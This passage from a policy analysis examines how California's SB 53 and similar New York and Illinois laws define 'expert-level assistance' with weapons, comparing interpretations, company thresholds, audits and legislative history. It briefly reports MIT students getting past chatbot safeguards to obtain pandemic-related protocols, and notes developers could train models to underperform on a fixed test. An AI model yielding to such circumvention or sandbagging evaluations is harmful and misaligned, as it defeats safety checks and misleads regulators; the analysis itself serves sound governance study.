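Some summaries of these laws present the two parts as alternatives, as though either were enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* does this with expert-level assistance and the casualty and damage figures. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary of the Illinois law, does the same with that law's nearly identical definition. The table shows how the readings differ for weapons assistance.

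| Model's help with a weapon | Foreseeable harm | Catastrophic risk under the Act | Under the either-or summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | More than 50 people | Yes | Yes |
| Expert-level | Ten people | No | Yes |
| Below expert level | More than 50 people | No | Yes |

In the last row, the phrase "expert-level" limits the weapons clause more than any other wording. The clause would not cover a model that gave mediocre help, even if that help was good enough to contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

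The harm figures in California's Act are also much lower than those in some company frameworks. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, so a model could fall far short of CB-2 and still pose a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The Act requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk. A developer whose only biological threshold was set at the scale of a pandemic would miss many of the cases the definition covers.

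### Public information and other exclusions

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot defend its model by saying that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The exclusion sets a baseline for comparison, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's help with the tools of 2021.

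This baseline has no fixed year, unlike OpenAI's. Information that was obscure when a model came out may be on many websites a year later. If people post a chatbot's answers online, a developer might argue that the information is now available from a source other than a foundation model.

It is also unclear how much of an expert's help counts as information. Suppose ten published papers each contain one fact that a user needs, and a model picks out the ten facts and explains how they fit together. The explanation may not be public even though each fact is. Human advisers do much the same, so a broad reading of the exclusion would leave out much of what people normally mean by expert assistance.

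The Act also excludes harm from a model used together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion could matter in biology, where a general-purpose model may operate a specialized design program. The Act would usually not cover the design program itself, however capable it is, because the Act applies only to general-purpose models above the computing limit.

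### What depends on the phrase

Most of the Act's duties concern disclosure, and the most demanding apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. The Act does not prohibit releasing a model that gives expert-level assistance, nor does it require a developer to pause.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and reduces them. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results. By default, every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These duties apply whether or not the model reaches expert level, since a developer has to assess the risk before it knows whether the model has reached that level.

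The meaning of the phrase matters more in three other parts of the Act:

- Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable.
- They must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
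- They must not retaliate against employees who work on safety incidents for disclosing a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose the definition covers all foundation models, including those below the computing limit.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation.

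The Act also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which gives a company's definition of an expert some legal force. If a developer writes that it will add safeguards once a model matches a virologist with a PhD, and then releases such a model without them, the attorney general can seek a penalty without first proving what "expert-level" means in the statute. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, which has three tiers for biological capability, to meet these obligations.

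A company can still change its definition, but the Act requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement would apply to a change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 if it appeared in a framework published under the Act. The justification doesn't have to persuade anyone, but critics would at least be able to read the company's reasons.

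### One imagined model under four readings

Suppose a model scores 45 percent on a test of practical virology problems. The median virologist with a PhD scores 30 percent, one of the best specialists in the world scores 60, and a team of specialists without a time limit scores 80. A typical virologist who uses the model scores 50, and one who can consult a human colleague instead of the model scores 55. To isolate the legal question, assume that the scores fairly measure the help the model could give with a weapon, and that this help could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties.

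| Meaning of "expert" | Scores compared | "Expert-level assistance"? |
|---|---|---|
| Median credentialed expert | 45 and 30 | Yes |
| Top specialist | 45 and 60 | No |
| Expert team | 45 and 80 | No |
| Assisted expert | 50 with the model, 55 with a colleague, 30 with neither | Yes if a large gain is enough; no if the model has to match the colleague |

If the developer announces that the model poses no catastrophic biological risk, the statement is false if "expert" in the law means a median expert, but true if it means a top specialist. The good-faith exception would probably protect a developer that had sincerely chosen the second meaning, at least until a court or regulator rejected it, so the uncertainty is more of a problem for the attorney general than for the developer.

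If someone used the model in an attack that seriously injured 60 people, the first reading would require the developer to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Under a reading based on top specialists or teams, the weapons clause would not apply, and the developer might have no duty to report unless the incident fell under another part of the Act. It would be strange if the duty to report a mass-casualty attack depended on whether the model outperformed the best virologists or only typical ones. A company would probably report such an attack anyway, but the wording does not guarantee it.

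An employee is in a better position because the Act protects anyone with reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows a danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably takes "expert" to mean an ordinary virologist should be protected even if a court later decides the word means someone more skilled.

### What legislators appear to have meant

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier draft of the bill in which the phrase was part of a separate definition of "dangerous capability". That term meant a model's capacity to do any of four things, including providing expert-level assistance with a weapon. The draft also set the minimum at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

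In the same draft, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no requirement that the assistance be expert-level. The draft did set that requirement for weapons, which suggests that the drafters chose the qualifier deliberately and meant it to exclude some kinds of help. The exclusion for public information came later, so the qualifier was not just another way to exclude what anyone could read in a textbook.

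The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its analysis for a September hearing that amendments had merged the bill's separate definition of dangerous capability into its definition of catastrophic risk. Both analyses justify the list of capabilities on the grounds that each one "would have required expert-level knowledge" before frontier models existed. They contrast a search engine, which points a user to information, with a model that combines the information and guides the user through the work.

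This explanation supports reading the expert as an adviser whom the user would otherwise have needed. It also supports reading the expert as an ordinary specialist rather than one of the world's top experts, since the committee writes about expert knowledge in general and compares the skill needed for a large cyberattack with that of "a skilled computer scientist". The contrast with search engines suggests that the exclusion for public information should not cover scattered facts that a model has combined.

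In the phrase "expert-level assistance", "expert" probably means an ordinary specialist in the relevant field, though the Act does not settle how to measure that specialist's help. A developer could argue that legislators had leading specialists in mind, because the committee's biological example is a model that guides someone in making a previously unknown pathogen, which few virologists could do. But a court would probably not rely much on one example, and the Act requires that it be interpreted liberally to achieve its purposes.

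### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition of harm. A 2026 amendment replaced it with California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition keeps the same general categories of model conduct but, unlike the original, specifies that the help with weapons must be expert-level.

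The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also leaves "expert-level" undefined. But it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt the rules needed to implement the law. That office could presumably explain what the term means without waiting for a lawsuit or a new bill. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to the law.

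California has no equivalent. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept certain federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. The Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but this duty does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

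Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same phrase, "expert-level assistance", and the same casualty and damage figures (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
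|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons wording | Expert-level assistance | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires the auditor to report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Deciding whether a model gives expert-level assistance is not part of the auditor's task. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the bill does not mention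 expertise in biology.

Two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite results if one defines an expert in its framework as a virologist with a PhD and the other as one of the leading people in the field. The first could find that its model has crossed the threshold, and the second that its model has not. Both can pass the audit if they follow their own procedures. Such an audit is valuable because it can reveal that a company ignored its definition, but it will not make the two companies' results comparable.

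The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits too, starting in 2030, and that legislators removed the requirement to address opposition to the bill. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

### Laws and codes that refer to non-experts or barriers

Other official texts describe the danger by how a model would help its users. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in 2025, referred to models that lower the barrier to such weapons for non-experts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors.

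Under wording like this, an evaluator needs an uplift trial rather than a ranking of the model against experts. For example, a model might explain things no better than a good undergraduate tutor, but its patient help might still raise novices' chance of completing a dangerous project from 2 to 6 percent. That model would have lowered a barrier, yet a court might find that its assistance was not expert-level.

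Conversely, the model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave expert-level instruction in biology by their definition, but not material uplift. It would meet the part of California's definition that describes the model's help, but not a test based on barriers. The result would not automatically be a catastrophic risk under California's law, which also requires a material risk of mass casualties.

The two approaches also treat expert users differently. The executive order referred to non-experts, so it left out a model that helps only trained virologists. California's definition does not specify the user, so it covers expert-level help to a novice, a recent PhD or a state laboratory. A standard based on barriers to entry falls somewhere between these, because a trained scientist can also face a barrier, such as the lack of a colleague with a rare skill.

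Wording based on barriers also leaves open how far a barrier must fall and which non-experts count. A trial large enough to answer those questions is expensive. Comparing a model with an expert is cheaper, which may partly explain why this comparison is so common even when the concern is about novices.

### Expert and PhD-level claims in official reports

Legislators and regulators often learn what models can do from official summaries, which can give even less detail about a result than a company's system card does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes in its September analysis that OpenAI's o3 performed strongly on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, "exceeding human experts in certain cases". The committee's source is OpenAI's launch announcement. The sentence does not identify the tests, the experts or the scores, or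 mention biology.

The committee's main evidence on biology is a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help people without specialist training cause a pandemic. They got around the chatbots' safeguards and obtained protocols and other guidance. The committee takes this as a sign that models could make sensitive knowledge easier to obtain.

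That is a reasonable use of the exercise, but it has little bearing on whether the help was expert-level. The committee's account mentions no comparison group that used only a search engine, no experts who attempted the same task, and no check of whether the protocols would work. Later trials with novices did have control groups.

Another example the committee gave in support of the Act is from 2022, when researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it proposed toxic chemicals instead. That system was built for a single purpose and predates models trained with 10^26 operations, so it would not be a frontier model and would fall outside the Act.

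The committee does include caveats. It writes that models could enable untrained people to make biological weapons "at least in theory", and it describes some of the less established risks as still debated. It also quotes the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. That report warns that early precautions based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

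The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report repeats the finding that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists, each of whom worked alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares models with PhD-level experts in its Frontier AI Trends Report.

"PhD-level" covers a wide range of people, though it sounds more precise than "expert-level" because a doctorate is easy to verify. On OpenAI's ProtocolQA test, a model can score above the median PhD scientist but well below the 80th percentile. A PhD in a neighboring field is also a weaker qualification than one in the subject of the test, a distinction that short summaries rarely include.

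Percentages in such summaries can also mislead. If PhD biologists score 40 percent on a test, a claim that a model does "50 percent better" could mean that the model scores 60 percent, which is 1.5 times their score. A reader may take it to mean 90 percent, which is 50 percentage points higher. Giving both raw scores would avoid the confusion and add very little length.

PhD-level knowledge also differs from expert-level assistance. To conclude from a knowledge test that a model poses a catastrophic risk under California's definition, one would also have to show that the knowledge concerns weapons, that the model conveys it to users in a usable form, and that the result could foreseeably harm more than 50 people. An official report that finds PhD-level performance in biology is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but it does not establish those three points.

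### A flexible standard and a measurable one

A legislature has good reasons to leave "expert-level" undefined. Tests become outdated quickly. If California had written the Virology Capabilities Test into SB 53 and set the threshold at the average virologist's score, every leading model would already have exceeded it when the bill passed. A fixed test would also give developers a reason to train their models to do badly on it or to refuse its questions.

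When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, he wrote that "adaptability is critical" with such a young technology. The working group he then appointed warned against relying on a single threshold and advised policymakers to make it possible to change what thresholds measure as well as their numerical values. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the working group gave the EU's AI Act as an example. That law sets a default computing threshold but lets the regulator consider other evidence, including benchmark results and the number of users.

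Courts are used to vague standards. They don't need a list of reasonable acts to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and they hear from expert witnesses when a case is technical. A judge who knew what a model had told a particular attacker could ask whether a competent virologist would have given similar help. That question would be easier to answer than a general one about the model's ability, because the judge would have a real conversation to examine.

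But a court can decide what the phrase means only after someone has sued, and in California only the attorney general can bring a civil action for penalties under the Act. If the case follows an attack, the ruling comes too late to prevent it. Developers have to classify a model before release, perhaps several times a year, and many will never receive a ruling. In the meantime, each company will apply its own reading.

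Another part of the Act requires California's Department of Technology to consider clarity when it recommends new definitions of a frontier model or developer. It must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law applies to it, how complex that determination would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. These are sensible criteria for a legal definition, but the department has no duty to apply them to "expert-level assistance", which does poorly on all three.

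A regulator could make the phrase more measurable, without choosing a test or a passing score, by requiring each developer to state whom it counts as an expert, whether it compares the model's answers or the model's help to users, what tools each side has, and what year the comparison refers to. An auditor could then check that the developer had used the same definition throughout, and readers could see when two developers had used different ones. Developers could still replace their tests as models improved.

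This would not specify how good the model's help must be, and a company could still choose a convenient definition, but it would have to do so in public, where a regulator could object. New York's new office seems best placed to try it, since it can write rules and the law already requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail". A New York rule would not bind the other two states, but a company that sells the same model in all three has little reason to keep separate definitions for statutes with the same wording. One state's rule could therefore, in practice, largely determine what the phrase means.
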